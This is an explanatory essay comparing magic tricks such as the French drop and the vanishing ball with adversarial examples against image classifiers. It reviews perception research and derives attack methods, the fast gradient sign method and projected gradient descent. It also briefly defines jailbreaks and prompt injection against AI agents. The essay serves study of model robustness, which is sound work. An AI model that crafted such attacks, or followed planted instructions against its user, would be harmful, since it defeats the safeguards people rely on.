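# Magic Tricks and Imperceptible Perturbations as Models of Attacks on AI Systems

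## What do a magic trick and an adversarial example have in common?

A magic trick is a performance that gives people the experience of an impossible event. An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. The best-known kind dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a "hardly perceptible" change to an image could make a neural network mislabel it. Since then a handful of researchers have compared such inputs with visual illusions and, less often, with conjuring. The comparison matters for AI security because it suggests that an attacker might look for weaknesses in what a system expects and infers, or in numerical quirks of how it processes its input.

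### A coin and a photograph

In a sleight called the French drop, a magician holds a coin in one hand and pretends to take it with the other. The taking hand imitates a real grasp but closes on nothing. According to *Investigating expert performance when observing magic effects*, the same movement hides the coin as it drops into the palm of the hand that was holding it. Spectators think the coin is in the closed fist, so it seems to have vanished when the fist opens.

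The spectators are fooled about one thing, the location of a coin. The magician had to know what a real transfer looks like well enough to copy it, and also relied on nearly everyone's habit of treating a hidden object as still being where it seemed to go. *A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection* points out that such methods work only as long as the spectator misreads the event. But the magician needed no special knowledge of any one spectator.

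The photograph comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They took a picture of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled correctly, and raised or lowered its pixel values by 0.007 on the network's numerical scale, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one a gibbon with high confidence.

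This time the target is a classifier, and "deceived" means only that its output is wrong. It misidentifies what the picture shows, while a person looking at the same picture does not. The attackers had to know the network's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, because they used them to calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. They did not need to know what pandas or gibbons look like. They also did not choose "gibbon" as the wrong label, since their method only pushes a picture away from the right label, and any wrong one can result.

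### Terms

Magicians and psychologists distinguish a trick's effect from its method. The effect is what spectators think happened (the coin vanished from the fist), and the method is what the magician did (kept it in the other hand). Rensink and Kuhn note in *A framework for using magic to study the mind* (2015) that one effect usually has several possible methods, and that one method can serve several effects.

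A prior is what an observer or model takes to be likely before it sees the evidence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, mentions the photographed dress whose colors people could not agree about. The usual explanation is that, from the same pixels, viewers who expect bluish light see the dress as white and gold, while viewers who expect warm light see it as blue and black. A social cue is a signal from another agent, such as gaze, authority or a shared commitment, that guides what the observer believes or does. For example, a magician gives a social cue by looking up after an imaginary ball.

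In machine learning, a perturbation is the difference between an original input and the altered version. It is imperceptible if it is too small for a person to notice. An attacker with white-box access, which Goodfellow and his co-authors had, can inspect the model's parameters, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs. An attack transfers if it succeeds against a target it was not made for. Szegedy and his co-authors had already found that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. Researchers commonly measure attacks by their success rate, the share of attempts in which the target does what the attacker wants.

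More terms came into use with chatbots and their successors. A jailbreak is an input from the user that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection places instructions in outside content, such as an email or web page, to make a model act against its user's wishes. It matters most for agents, AI systems that take actions such as browsing or sending email on a user's behalf, because an agent that follows a planted instruction may do something irreversible. Many of these attacks are semantic exploits, which work through what the content means to the target, as a plausible request or a natural gesture does.

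### Five points of comparison

The coin and the photograph differ on five points that also matter for attacks on AI systems in use.

| | Coin transfer | Panda photograph |
|---|---|---|
| What does it exploit? | Priors about hidden objects and familiar gestures | The network's sensitivity to many tiny pixel changes that add up |
| Can a bystander see it? | The gesture yes, the retained coin no | No |
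| What access does it need? | General knowledge of people | The network's parameters |
| How far does it transfer? | To most people in the room | To some other networks, and barely to people |
| What stops it? | Often, knowing the method | Training on such examples, in part |

Some of these entries are more approximate than they look. A bystander at a magic show is another spectator with the same priors, and so falls for the trick too. In an attack on an AI system, the bystander is a person who might check what the system is reading. That person could notice a suspicious sentence in an email but couldn't see the perturbation in the panda image.

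Transfer also needs a qualification. Rensink and Kuhn say that a method has to fool virtually an entire audience for a trick to work, but measured rates can be lower. In an experiment that *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick* recounts, 63% of adults reported seeing a ball rise into the air when the magician had only pretended to throw it. That is still a high rate for a deception that nobody tailored to its audience.

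In *Magic and cognition*, De Lucas and Duñabeitia (2026) reviewed 55 empirical studies and found that people who know a trick's method in advance are better at catching it. Some tricks still fool people who know the method, particularly tricks that rely on how vision fills in the hidden part of an object. The main defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training data and helps but doesn't solve the problem. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of the best adversarially trained classifiers. They were right 71 to 80% of the time on clean photographs, and 42 to 62% of the time under a standard battery of attacks that could move each pixel by at most 4 steps out of 255.

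### Are illusions adversarial examples?

The most direct link to magic comes from Zaghi-Lara, Gea and colleagues (2019). In *Playing magic tricks to deep neural networks untangles human deception*, they trained a tracking network on coin tricks and treated it as an "artificial spectator". They acknowledged that the analogy between adversarial images and what they called adversarial tricks "remains to be concretely drawn". The fuller debate concerns visual illusions, which is indirectly relevant to magic because many tricks use them.

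Wiyatno and his co-authors argue that the parallel between illusions and adversarial examples is more than superficial. On one explanation, an adversarial perturbation pushes an input outside the range of natural inputs, where the patterns the model has learned no longer work well, and illusions do the same to mechanisms that normally make human perception more accurate. They also point out that scientists use illusions to study the brain and adversarial examples to study networks, and they cite evidence that the same images can fool both people and networks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, built perturbations to fool ten networks at once, showed the pictures to 38 people for roughly 63 to 71 milliseconds, and found that the perturbations influenced their answers.

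These arguments differ in strength. X-rays and questionnaires are both good probes but have little else in common, so the fact that two things make good probes is weak evidence that they are alike. The argument from mechanism depends on a contested account of why perturbations work. Goodfellow and his co-authors, for example, attributed their effect to the way small changes add up in networks that behave almost linearly. The argument also fits conjuring less well than it fits illusions. A good French drop succeeds because it looks like an ordinary gesture. Rensink and Kuhn cite the magicians' principle that natural actions arouse less suspicion than unnatural ones, and a performer whose movements were visibly unnatural would get caught.

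The opposing case comes from Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, who hold that no known visual illusion is an adversarial example. They start from the formal definition. Take any image *i* that a classifier *f* correctly labels *l*. A perturbation δ is adversarial if

f(i + δ) ≠ l, while ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and ε is the limit on it. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value. A targeted attack also requires f(i + δ) to equal a label the attacker chose beforehand.

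An attacker can take a photograph of almost anything and make an ordinary classifier give it almost any label. Illusions, however, depend on special stimuli. The Kanizsa triangle needs a particular arrangement of shapes and the Necker cube needs a particular viewing angle, and nobody can turn an arbitrary photograph into either with a tiny edit. Elsayed and his co-authors, who are friendlier to the comparison, agree that illusions generally do not resemble small perturbations of natural images.

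Wichmann and Geirhos go further with what they call the crocodile conjecture. A standard classifier will label a picture of bananas a crocodile after a change of at most 1% of the brightness range at each pixel. They think no change within that limit could make a person make the same mistake. They say they would be proved wrong if people chose crocodile in a forced choice between banana and crocodile, with the picture in the centre of gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. The flashed-image experiment does not meet that standard. Its viewers were only about 75% right on the unaltered pictures, where guessing gives 50%, and they chose between similar categories such as cat and dog. The perturbations were also large enough to notice.

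Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) posed a stronger challenge in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used adversarially trained networks to design changes to pictures, then showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds. With the largest changes they allowed, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes targeted one of nine categories, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. This comes much closer to the formal definition than any illusion does, because the method can start from an arbitrary picture and steer people towards a chosen category.

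Gaziv and his co-authors used larger changes than the conjecture allows. They measured size as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values, and allowed up to 30. Their pictures have 150,528 pixel values, so changing every one by the conjecture's 0.01 gives 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. Their limit was nearly eight times that. Much smaller changes do have some effect on people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), participants compared two near-identical pictures for as long as they liked and were asked, for instance, which was more like a cat. The perturbations shifted choices by a few percentage points in the direction the networks predicted, but they didn't make people mistake one object for another. The conjecture still stands, though the evidence comes closer to contradicting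 it than it did in early 2023.

### What depends on the definition

Much of this disagreement is about how to define "adversarial example". Elsayed and his co-authors define it broadly as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. They reject, with good reason, the common idea that the change to the input must be imperceptible. Changing what someone sees changes what they perceive, so that requirement would make adversarial examples for people impossible by definition. Wichmann and Geirhos avoid this problem by limiting how much the pixels can change, so an experiment could disprove their conjecture.

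Neither definition fully settles what counts as a mistake. Human judgment supplies the right answer for the panda, but it isn't an independent standard when people are the target. Elsayed and his co-authors assume that a small perturbation doesn't change an image's true category, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that common attacks produce some images that fool people too. If nine in ten viewers no longer see a dog in such an image, "dog" may no longer be the correct label. A magic trick avoids this problem because anyone can check which hand holds the coin.

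The choice of definition also determines which attacks on AI belong to the subject. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the narrow definition, in which an adversarial example is a small change to a natural input. This excludes both the French drop and a jailbreak that consists of a persuasive paragraph, because there is no original input from which to measure a small distance. The broad definition includes both, but then we learn very little from the shared name, which doesn't specify what the attack exploits, who could spot it, or what would stop it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things, which is more informative than asking whether a person could see the change.

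Whether the human brain is vulnerable to the same attacks also matters to defenders. Elsayed and his co-authors observe that if the brain resists some class of adversarial examples, resistance is possible and engineers can look for a similar mechanism. If the brain is vulnerable too, engineers might do better to build systems that stay secure even though some of their parts can be fooled. The evidence suggests that the brain resists tiny perturbations, and Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions in Humans and AI*, accordingly class sensitivity to them as an illusion peculiar to AI. But magic tricks show that people are still vulnerable to deception in general.

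Progress on the narrow problem does not bring a model's judgments into line with people's either. Reznik and colleagues created 1,008 pictures on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the classifiers' two labels.

On the pictures made to expose a given classifier, its label matched an individual person's choice about half the time, the same as chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched that person's choice about 86% of the time. These pictures were designed to be the hardest case. On the same set, 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that were not used to make the pictures agreed with people 67% of the time on average, while one person agreed with another 81% of the time.

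## How does a magic trick use what spectators expect?

In a French drop, the magician pretends to take a coin from one hand with the other but leaves it where it is. Even in a real transfer, the taking hand would cover the coin at the crucial moment, so spectators have to infer where the coin went. The rest of the trick depends on that inference.

### Three seconds of a French drop

Phillips, Natter and Egan (2015), in *Magically deceptive biological motion*, filmed an experienced magician and a beginner performing the sleight. They divided it into an approach, a capture and a retreat, which together took 3.2 seconds on average.

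The performer first holds the coin between the thumb and fingers of one hand, keeping both hands open so that spectators can see they hold nothing else. The empty hand then approaches with its thumb and index finger set as if to grip the coin. During the capture, which lasts about 0.9 seconds, the empty hand's fingers cover the coin as it drops. In the retreat, the hands separate, and the empty hand moves away as a closed fist.

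A hand holding a coin looks stiffer than an empty one. Phillips and his colleagues measured both muscle activity and movement and found that the better deceptions combined smooth, minimal motion with an exaggerated shift of tension from one hand to the other. The magician tightens the empty fist and relaxes the hand that still has the coin.

All of this has to look natural, and the writers on magic summarised in *On the cognitive bases of illusionism* also want every gesture to have an obvious reason. Looking natural takes practice. In a study described in *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick*, untrained people moved their hands quite differently when miming picking up an object than when really grasping it, while magicians' mimed grasps were much closer to real ones. According to *Investigating expert performance when observing magic effects*, magicians had this advantage only when they could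 see the object, as they can in a French drop.

A spectator sees a coin in one hand, then sees the other hand appear to take it and close. People learn to pass things between their hands early in life and rarely think about it afterwards, so spectators unconsciously fill in the moment they didn't see. They also assume that hidden objects continue to exist, which psychologists call object permanence, so they conclude that the coin is in the closed hand.

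The performer often waits before opening the fist. *A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection* gives two reasons. Spectators who have watched a closed fist for several seconds are less likely to suspect the transfer, and the delay separates the secret action from its result. The wait also gives the performer time to add what magicians call a convincer, a false sign that the coin is in the fist, and to rule out other explanations, for instance by pulling up a sleeve. When the fist opens, the coin seems to have vanished, though it was never in that hand.

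The experimental evidence on delay is less clear than the advice. *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick* also describes an experiment with a poker chip in which viewers rated the vanish as more magical when the empty hand opened sooner. These ratings don't measure whether viewers worked out the method, so waiting could still reduce suspicion, as magicians say, while making the trick less astonishing.

### The Bayesian account

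*Magic, Bayes and wows* (Grassi and Bartels, 2021) describes magic in terms of Bayesian predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will deliver and corrects its beliefs when a prediction is wrong. In this account, the "wow" of a trick is the surprise caused by a large prediction error. Misdirection is anything the magician does to increase that surprise, by creating new beliefs, relying on old ones or controlling what spectators attend to.

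Some invented numbers show how this applies to the coin. Suppose a spectator who sees a natural-looking pass starts out 99% sure that such a pass moves the coin. Let E be everything the spectator can see of this particular pass. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

P(moved | E) / P(stayed | E) = [P(moved) / P(stayed)] × [P(E | moved) / P(E | stayed)]

The first fraction on the right is 0.99 / 0.01, or 99 to 1. If the magician is good, the pass looks the same whether or not the coin moves, so the second fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 99 to 1. The spectator learns nothing from watching, but is already too sure to feel a need for more evidence.

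The fist then opens and is empty. If the coin had moved, the chance of seeing an empty fist would be tiny, say 1 in 10,000 to allow for a spectator who overlooks the coin. If the coin stayed behind, an empty fist is certain. The odds that the coin moved become 99 × 0.0001, or about 0.01 to 1, so the spectator should now be 99% sure that it never moved.

One can also measure the surprise in bits, as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the spectator gave to the event. The spectator gave the empty fist a probability of 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.0101. This comes to 6.6 bits, about as surprising as a tossed coin landing heads six or seven times in a row. Finding the coin in the fist would have produced about 0.015 bits.

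Phillips and his co-authors tested something close to the assumption that both versions look the same. They showed 13 students 68 clips, half of real transfers and half of false ones, with the performer's head out of frame. The students picked the correct hand 74% of the time when the beginner performed and 56% of the time when the expert did, where guessing gives 50%. Showing them the answer after each clip did not help. The students knew that a transfer might be false, so they had no 99% expectation to mislead them. The expert fooled them because the two versions looked nearly alike.

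Their results also show how much the prior matters. If viewers who think the expert's pass looks false are right 56% of the time, their impression favours a false pass by odds of about 1.3 to 1. A spectator who starts out 99% sure that the pass is real and has the same impression should drop only to 98.7%. For the beginner's pass, the figure is about 97%. These estimates are rough because the students leaned towards suspecting a false pass. So a spectator with no reason for suspicion would hardly doubt even a clumsy French drop. Magicians need the expert version because people at a magic show do have reasons to be suspicious.

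There is also evidence that the surprise depends on what viewers expect. In *An fMRI investigation of expectation violation in magic tricks* (Danek, Öllinger and colleagues, 2015), a magician performed 24 tricks and 24 matching actions without a trick. In one pair, he showed three coins, closed his hand, shook it, and opened it to show two coins in the trick and all three in the matching action. Fifteen people rated the clips from 1 to 4. The tricks averaged 2.9 for surprise and 3.2 for violating cause and effect, while the matching clips averaged 1.2 and 1.0.

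Plikat, Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical surprise signals in naturalistic violation of expectations*, showed 24 people in a brain scanner the same videos before and after explaining the tricks. Frontal and parietal areas responded to the tricks whether an object appeared, vanished or changed colour. Part of that response depended on whether viewers knew the explanation, and this difference must have come from the viewers because the videos were identical.

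None of this shows that the brain performs the calculation above. Almost any theory of perception allows for a special response to unexpected events, and a researcher who can choose any prior can fit the Bayesian account to nearly any result afterwards. For now, the account is more useful for listing what a magician has to influence than for predicting who will fall for which trick.

### Why spectators don't conclude that the coin never moved

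According to the calculation, the reveal should expose the trick. A spectator who is 99% confident in "moved" before the reveal should be 99% confident in "stayed" after it, which is correct. Some spectators do reach this conclusion, but many don't.

Spectators can miss the truth even after seeing the empty fist, partly because they have more than two explanations to choose from. Suppose a spectator is 99% sure that the coin went into the fist, and that this includes a 0.5% chance that it then left by some hidden route, such as the sleeve. The empty fist practically eliminates the explanation that the coin is still there. The truth, that the coin never moved, started at 1%, so it is now only twice as likely as the hidden route. Suppose the magician also uses a convincer, such as a click that seems to come from the closed fist, and that the click is 20 times as likely if the coin really went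 in. This reduces the 1% for the truth to the equivalent of 0.05%, which makes the hidden route ten times as likely as the truth.

De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe an experiment in which a magician pretended to toss a coin into the air. More viewers saw the coin rise and disappear when they heard a sound during the fake toss, and the effect was stronger when the sound matched a toss.

By the same reasoning, ruling out other explanations can backfire. A magician who only pulls up a sleeve removes a false solution, which makes the true one seem more likely. The coin trick seems impossible rather than just puzzling only if the spectator also rules out the true solution. The natural gesture and the convincer are meant to make the spectator do so.

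A false solution can also keep people from finding the true one. De Lucas and Duñabeitia report a study of a card trick whose secret was that all the cards were identical. After hearing one unlikely false explanation, 80% of people failed to find the real one even when the researchers invited them to look for an alternative, and they assumed that no simpler solution existed. Bayes' rule doesn't predict this because it compares explanations that someone has already thought of, and these people never thought of the right one.

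Sometimes vision itself seems to keep spectators from thinking of the right explanation. Svalebjørg, Øhrn and Ekroll (2020), in *The Illusion of Absence in Magic Tricks*, studied the impression that there is nothing behind an object in the foreground. Their first example is a cigarette that seems to vanish when the magician hides it behind a finger. The secret is simple, but viewers have trouble finding it because the space behind the finger looks empty.

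Spectators may overlook a cigarette hidden behind a finger because the visual system avoids interpretations that depend on an exact viewpoint. The finger hides the cigarette only if the two line up almost perfectly with the viewer's eye. That would be an unlikely coincidence in daily life, but the magician arranges it on purpose. This preference is also a prior, but it acts before the spectator starts to reason. The explanation seems weaker for a coin in a palm, since a whole hand can hide a coin from many angles.

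To test how persistent the impression is, the researchers had 75 people watch nine tricks three times each and write down how they thought each one worked. Three tricks, including a false transfer of a cigarette, relied on the illusion of absence. Three relied on amodal completion, the way vision fills in the hidden part of an object, as when a short rope and a long one look like a single loop. The other three relied on misdirecting attention or reasoning. People worked out far more of the last group, and improved most on them between the first and second viewings. They solved few of the other six even after the third viewing.

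The statistical evidence for that difference is very strong, but it concerns only nine tricks, and the groups may differ in other ways that make a secret hard to guess. Also, only 75 of the 518 people who clicked on the study's link below a magic video finished it. *Never Repeat the Same Trick Twice*, an earlier experiment with 40 people, found that tricks based on amodal completion still work when repeated. *The Other Side of Magic* argues that many elements of such tricks are essentially self-working, because automatic processes in the spectator do what would otherwise take skill. The French drop seems to use both automatic processes and skill. The spectator's automatic processes handle the hidden coin, but the gesture takes skill, as the gap between the expert and the beginner showed.

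Another reason, perhaps the most important, is that a spectator who remembers *seeing* the coin move will treat the transfer as a fact. In Bayesian terms, the spectator's probability that the coin stayed has dropped from 1% to zero, and no evidence can raise it because updating only multiplies it.

In *The Vanishing Ball Illusion*, Kuhn and Rensink (2016) found people reasoning this way. The magician throws a ball once or twice, then only pretends to throw it, and many viewers see it rise anyway. Kuhn and Rensink asked 50 students to find out how the trick worked. Those who had not seen the illusory ball realised that the magician had only pretended to throw, while all of those who had seen it maintained that the ball went up and failed to come down. They knew something was wrong, but 96% of those whose explanations were clear enough to classify thought the ball had left through the top of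 the picture, compared with 17% of the students who had not seen the illusion.

### What makes the ball rise?

Researchers have also used the vanishing ball more than any other trick to separate expectation from social cues. In the best-known experiment, reported in *There's more to magic than meets the eye* (2006), Kuhn and Land showed 38 people one of two videos. In one, the magician's head and eyes followed an imaginary ball upwards on the fake throw. In the other, he looked at the hand that was hiding the ball. The illusion worked on 68% of viewers in the first group and 32% in the second. (*The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick* repeats a figure of 63% from the opening summary of Kuhn and Land's paper.) Kuhn and Land concluded that the magician's social cues produced the illusion.

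That conclusion went too far, because the experiment compared a helpful gaze with a harmful one and had no neutral version, so it could not show which of the two made the difference. Thomas and Didierjean (2015), in *No need for a social cue!*, tested two neutral versions. In the first, a black mask hid the magician's face. Since viewers might imagine the face behind the mask, in the second he stared at the camera throughout. Neither change made the trick significantly less effective. A third experiment repeated Kuhn and Land's comparison and found almost the same result.

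| Experiment | Viewers | Version of the trick | Share who saw the ball rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and Land | 38 | Gaze follows imaginary ball | 68% |
| | | Gaze on hiding hand | 32% |
| Thomas and Didierjean, first | 62 | Gaze follows imaginary ball | 68% |
| | | Face behind mask | 71% |
| Thomas and Didierjean, second | 70 | Gaze follows imaginary ball | 73% |
| | | Gaze on camera | 88% |
| Thomas and Didierjean, third | 120 | Gaze follows imaginary ball | 70% |
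| | | Gaze on hiding hand, last throw only | 33% |
| | | Gaze on hiding hand throughout | 43% |
| Kuhn and Rensink | 50 | One real throw first | 64% |
| | | No real throw | 32% |

With about 30 viewers in each group, the mask experiment could have missed a modest effect of gaze. But in both of the first two experiments, the version without a helpful gaze fooled slightly more people, so there is no sign that a helpful gaze strengthens the illusion. Gaze probably matters only when it conflicts with the pretended throw, and otherwise the throwing movement is enough. A magician who looks at his hand gives viewers evidence that the ball is still there and draws their attention to the hand's odd, tense position.

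De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe a coin-vanishing trick that became less convincing when viewers could see the magician's face. They conclude that social cues can strengthen or weaken an illusion, depending on their timing and how they fit the physical action.

Expectation has clearer effects. In Kuhn and Rensink's experiment, seeing one real throw beforehand doubled the share of viewers who saw the illusory ball. Yet nearly a third saw it without any real throw, so a lifetime of watching people throw things is sometimes enough. Viewers who saw the illusory ball put its last position equally high in both versions, about 6.7 centimetres above the point where the real ball had disappeared. Kuhn and Rensink estimated that, for at least 230 milliseconds, these viewers saw a ball that wasn't there.

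The fake throw affected what viewers thought they saw more than where they looked. On the real throws in Kuhn and Land's video, most people glanced at the magician's face and then looked at the ball in the air. On the fake throw, only 5 of the 19 people who saw the more deceptive version looked at the area above his head, yet most participants said they had watched the ball the whole time. Kuhn and Land take this to mean that separate systems control conscious perception and eye movements.

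Thomas and Didierjean point out that a fast-moving ball is hard to see anyway, so viewers who see no ball may assume that it moved too quickly. If so, seeing no ball is only weak evidence that nobody threw one, and a strong expectation can outweigh it. An empty fist at close range is much harder to explain away.

### An object that nobody showed

The vanishing ball trick uses a real ball, but *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick* tested whether expectation could also make people see an object that wasn't there. Online, 420 people watched five silent videos and described each one in writing. In the first four, a magician took a single object out of a brass cup. The object was a silver coin, a red ball, a poker chip, a silk handkerchief or a crayon, depending on the group. Three of these videos showed magic tricks and one showed an ordinary action, such as putting the coin between his teeth. In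 the fifth, he reached into the cup, took out nothing, and went through the motions of making an object vanish.

In the last video, 32% of the viewers described an object vanishing. But two thirds of these viewers wrote only that the magician had taken out "something" or "the object", which could be a loose way of describing a mime. The more convincing cases are the 45 people, 11% of the total, who named a particular object. Of these, 39 named the one they had seen in the earlier videos. The other six had seen a ball or a handkerchief but all reported a coin, perhaps because people expect a magician to make a coin disappear.

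The viewers' ratings support the distinction. When asked to rate how impossible the last video was from 0 to 100, those who named an object gave it 29, those who mentioned "something" gave it 8, and the rest gave it 1. Nobody reported a non-existent object in the first four videos, so people were not simply inventing things to please the researchers.

The experiment doesn't show whether they saw a coin at the time or added one when they wrote their accounts. That hardly matters to a magician, since either way the spectator will swear there was a coin. The rate does matter, though, and even on the generous count, expectation alone fooled fewer than half as many people as the vanishing ball does at its best, when viewers have real throws of a real ball to go on.

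### Do tricks work on everyone?

If tricks exploit assumptions that nearly everyone has, they should work on nearly everyone. The assumptions behind a vanishing trick are widespread. Plikat and colleagues cite evidence that infants learn during their first year that hidden objects continue to exist and that solid objects cannot pass through one another. De Lucas and Duñabeitia report a study in which tricks were more surprising when they broke rules people learn early in life.

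But viewers who share an expectation don't all respond the same way. In every version of the vanishing ball trick above, at least one viewer in eight resisted the illusion, and in most versions at least three in ten did. Thomas and Didierjean suggest that people differ in how they resolve the conflict between expecting a ball and not seeing one. Some trust their eyes and conclude that the ball never left. Some combine the two and see it vanish in mid-air. Others rely entirely on the expectation and see it fly out of the picture.

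Experience changes what spectators expect. *Investigating expert performance when observing magic effects* compared 165 non-magicians with 93 magicians, who watched a French drop, a similar sleight called a palm transfer, and real transfers that looked like them. Non-magicians and magicians with less than five years' practice tended to choose the wrong hand for both sleights. More experienced magicians usually chose correctly. But on the real transfer that resembled the French drop, where the coin was also out of sight, they did no better than chance, while non-magicians were mostly right. The researchers think that long practice had primed the magicians to expect deception in any ambiguous movement.

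De Lucas and Duñabeitia recount that autistic people were more susceptible to the vanishing ball illusion, although researchers had expected them to be less susceptible because they tend to be less sensitive to social cues. Autistic and non-autistic participants attended to the magician's face to a similar extent, but the autistic participants were slower to look at it and less likely to have their eyes on the ball at the critical moment. Thomas and Didierjean's results make the finding less puzzling, because if the illusion doesn't need social cues, there is no reason to expect weaker sensitivity to them to protect anyone.

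Evidence on age mostly concerns how people explain a trick. *Explanations of a magic trick across the life span* used a silent 15-second video of a vanishing pen, chosen because it can fool both children and adults without speech or explicit social cues. De Lucas and Duñabeitia found that younger children were more likely to take the event literally or suggest a supernatural cause, while older children proposed increasingly plausible mechanisms. Confidence in the explanations fell during childhood and rose again in adulthood, even when the explanation was wrong.

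Around 1900, the psychologist Norman Triplett performed the vanishing ball trick for schoolchildren, and 47% saw the ball rise. That is lower than the usual result for adults, but he performed in person and dropped the ball into his lap behind a desk, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of age.

Claims about how magic tricks work across cultures are stronger than the evidence for them. *Magic Curiosity Arousing Tricks (MagicCATs)*, a collection of videos for researchers, states that tricks can arouse curiosity and surprise regardless of language, education or cultural background because they need few words. Later work collected ratings of the videos from Italians, but ratings of surprise don't show how many people a method fooled.

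The vanishing ball allows one comparison between countries. The French students in Thomas and Didierjean's third experiment matched Kuhn and Land's British results almost exactly, with 70% against 68% for the helpful gaze and 32.5% against 32% for the harmful one. Two samples from neighbouring countries are a narrow basis for a claim about people in general. De Lucas and Duñabeitia reviewed 55 studies, 22 from the United Kingdom and 8 from the United States, and warn that this concentration limits how far the findings generalise.

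### Jays and monkeys

Other species provide a sharper test because their bodies may lead them to expect different things of a hand. The answers of the 165 non-magicians came from an earlier experiment, published in 2021, that the same Cambridge laboratory ran to compare people with Eurasian jays, birds of the crow family. The palm transfer and the French drop misled people but did not reliably mislead the jays. The fast pass, which moves the object too quickly to follow easily, misled both. Jays have no hands, so they may have no strong expectation about what a closing grip does to a coin, but they can still miss a fast movement.

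In 2023 the laboratory reported a similar experiment with three kinds of monkey, using food in place of a coin. The French drop usually fooled capuchins and squirrel monkeys but rarely fooled marmosets, which cannot make the thumb-and-finger pinch that the sleight imitates. The species differ in other ways too, so this result alone would not show that the grip was responsible. But when the performer instead pretended to grab the food with the whole fist, as marmosets do, the trick fooled all three species.

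## How does an imperceptible change to an input alter a model's answer?

A magician has to judge what spectators will expect of a hand, but an attacker with white-box access to an image classifier can calculate how its output will respond to a change in any pixel, because the network is a mathematical function whose parameters the attacker can read.

### One step

During training, developers measure a network's mistakes with a loss, J(θ, x, y). The loss is large when a network with parameters θ does badly on an input x whose correct label is y. Developers lower it by adjusting the parameters. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input. With δ again standing for the change to the input, and ε for the limit on each value, the attacker wants to

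maximise J(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

This is hard to solve exactly for a large network, but an approximation works when the change is small. Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to input value i. Together the slopes make up the gradient, ∇ₓJ, and

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Each term involves only one input value, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. Where the slope is positive, the best choice is to raise the value by the full ε, and where it is negative, to lower it by the full ε. The best change overall is

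δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method and used it to change the model's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". It is fast because backpropagation, which calculates gradients during training, gives all the slopes in a single pass.

For a simple linear classifier, the method finds the worst possible change exactly. Goodfellow and his co-authors tried it on a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ε of 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. A change that large is visible, but people can still read the digits.

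### Why the number of inputs matters

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results, with a high score meaning "panda". Let ε be 8/255, or about 0.031.

An attacker who changes every value in the harmful direction lowers the score by 0.031 × 0.001 for each of the 150,528 values, or about 4.7 in total. If each value instead goes up or down by coin toss, most of the effects cancel. The typical size of the net change grows only with the square root of the number of values, so it is 0.031 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.012.

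Suppose the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, and the classifier initially gives "panda" a probability of 90%. The random change lowers that probability to 89.9%. The aligned change lowers it to about 7%, although it changes no pixel by more than the random change does.

| Input values | Shift from aligned change | Shift from random change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (32 × 32 colour picture) | 0.096 | 0.0017 | 55 |
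| 150,528 (224 × 224 colour picture) | 4.7 | 0.012 | 388 |

The table assumes that the weights stay the same size as pictures get larger, though in practice they might shrink. But the ratio in the last column is the square root of the number of inputs, whatever the size of the weights. This is why a classifier can cope well with the grain in a photograph and still fail under attack, and why training on random noise prepares it poorly for an attack. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained one network on randomly altered digits, and it still got 86.2% of the gradient-sign images wrong. A network trained on gradient-sign images got 17.9% wrong.

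### Several steps

In a deep network the slopes change as the picture changes, so a direction that was best at the start may not be best halfway along. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y))].

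Here xᵗ is the picture after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label changes the picture in the direction that lowers the loss for that label.

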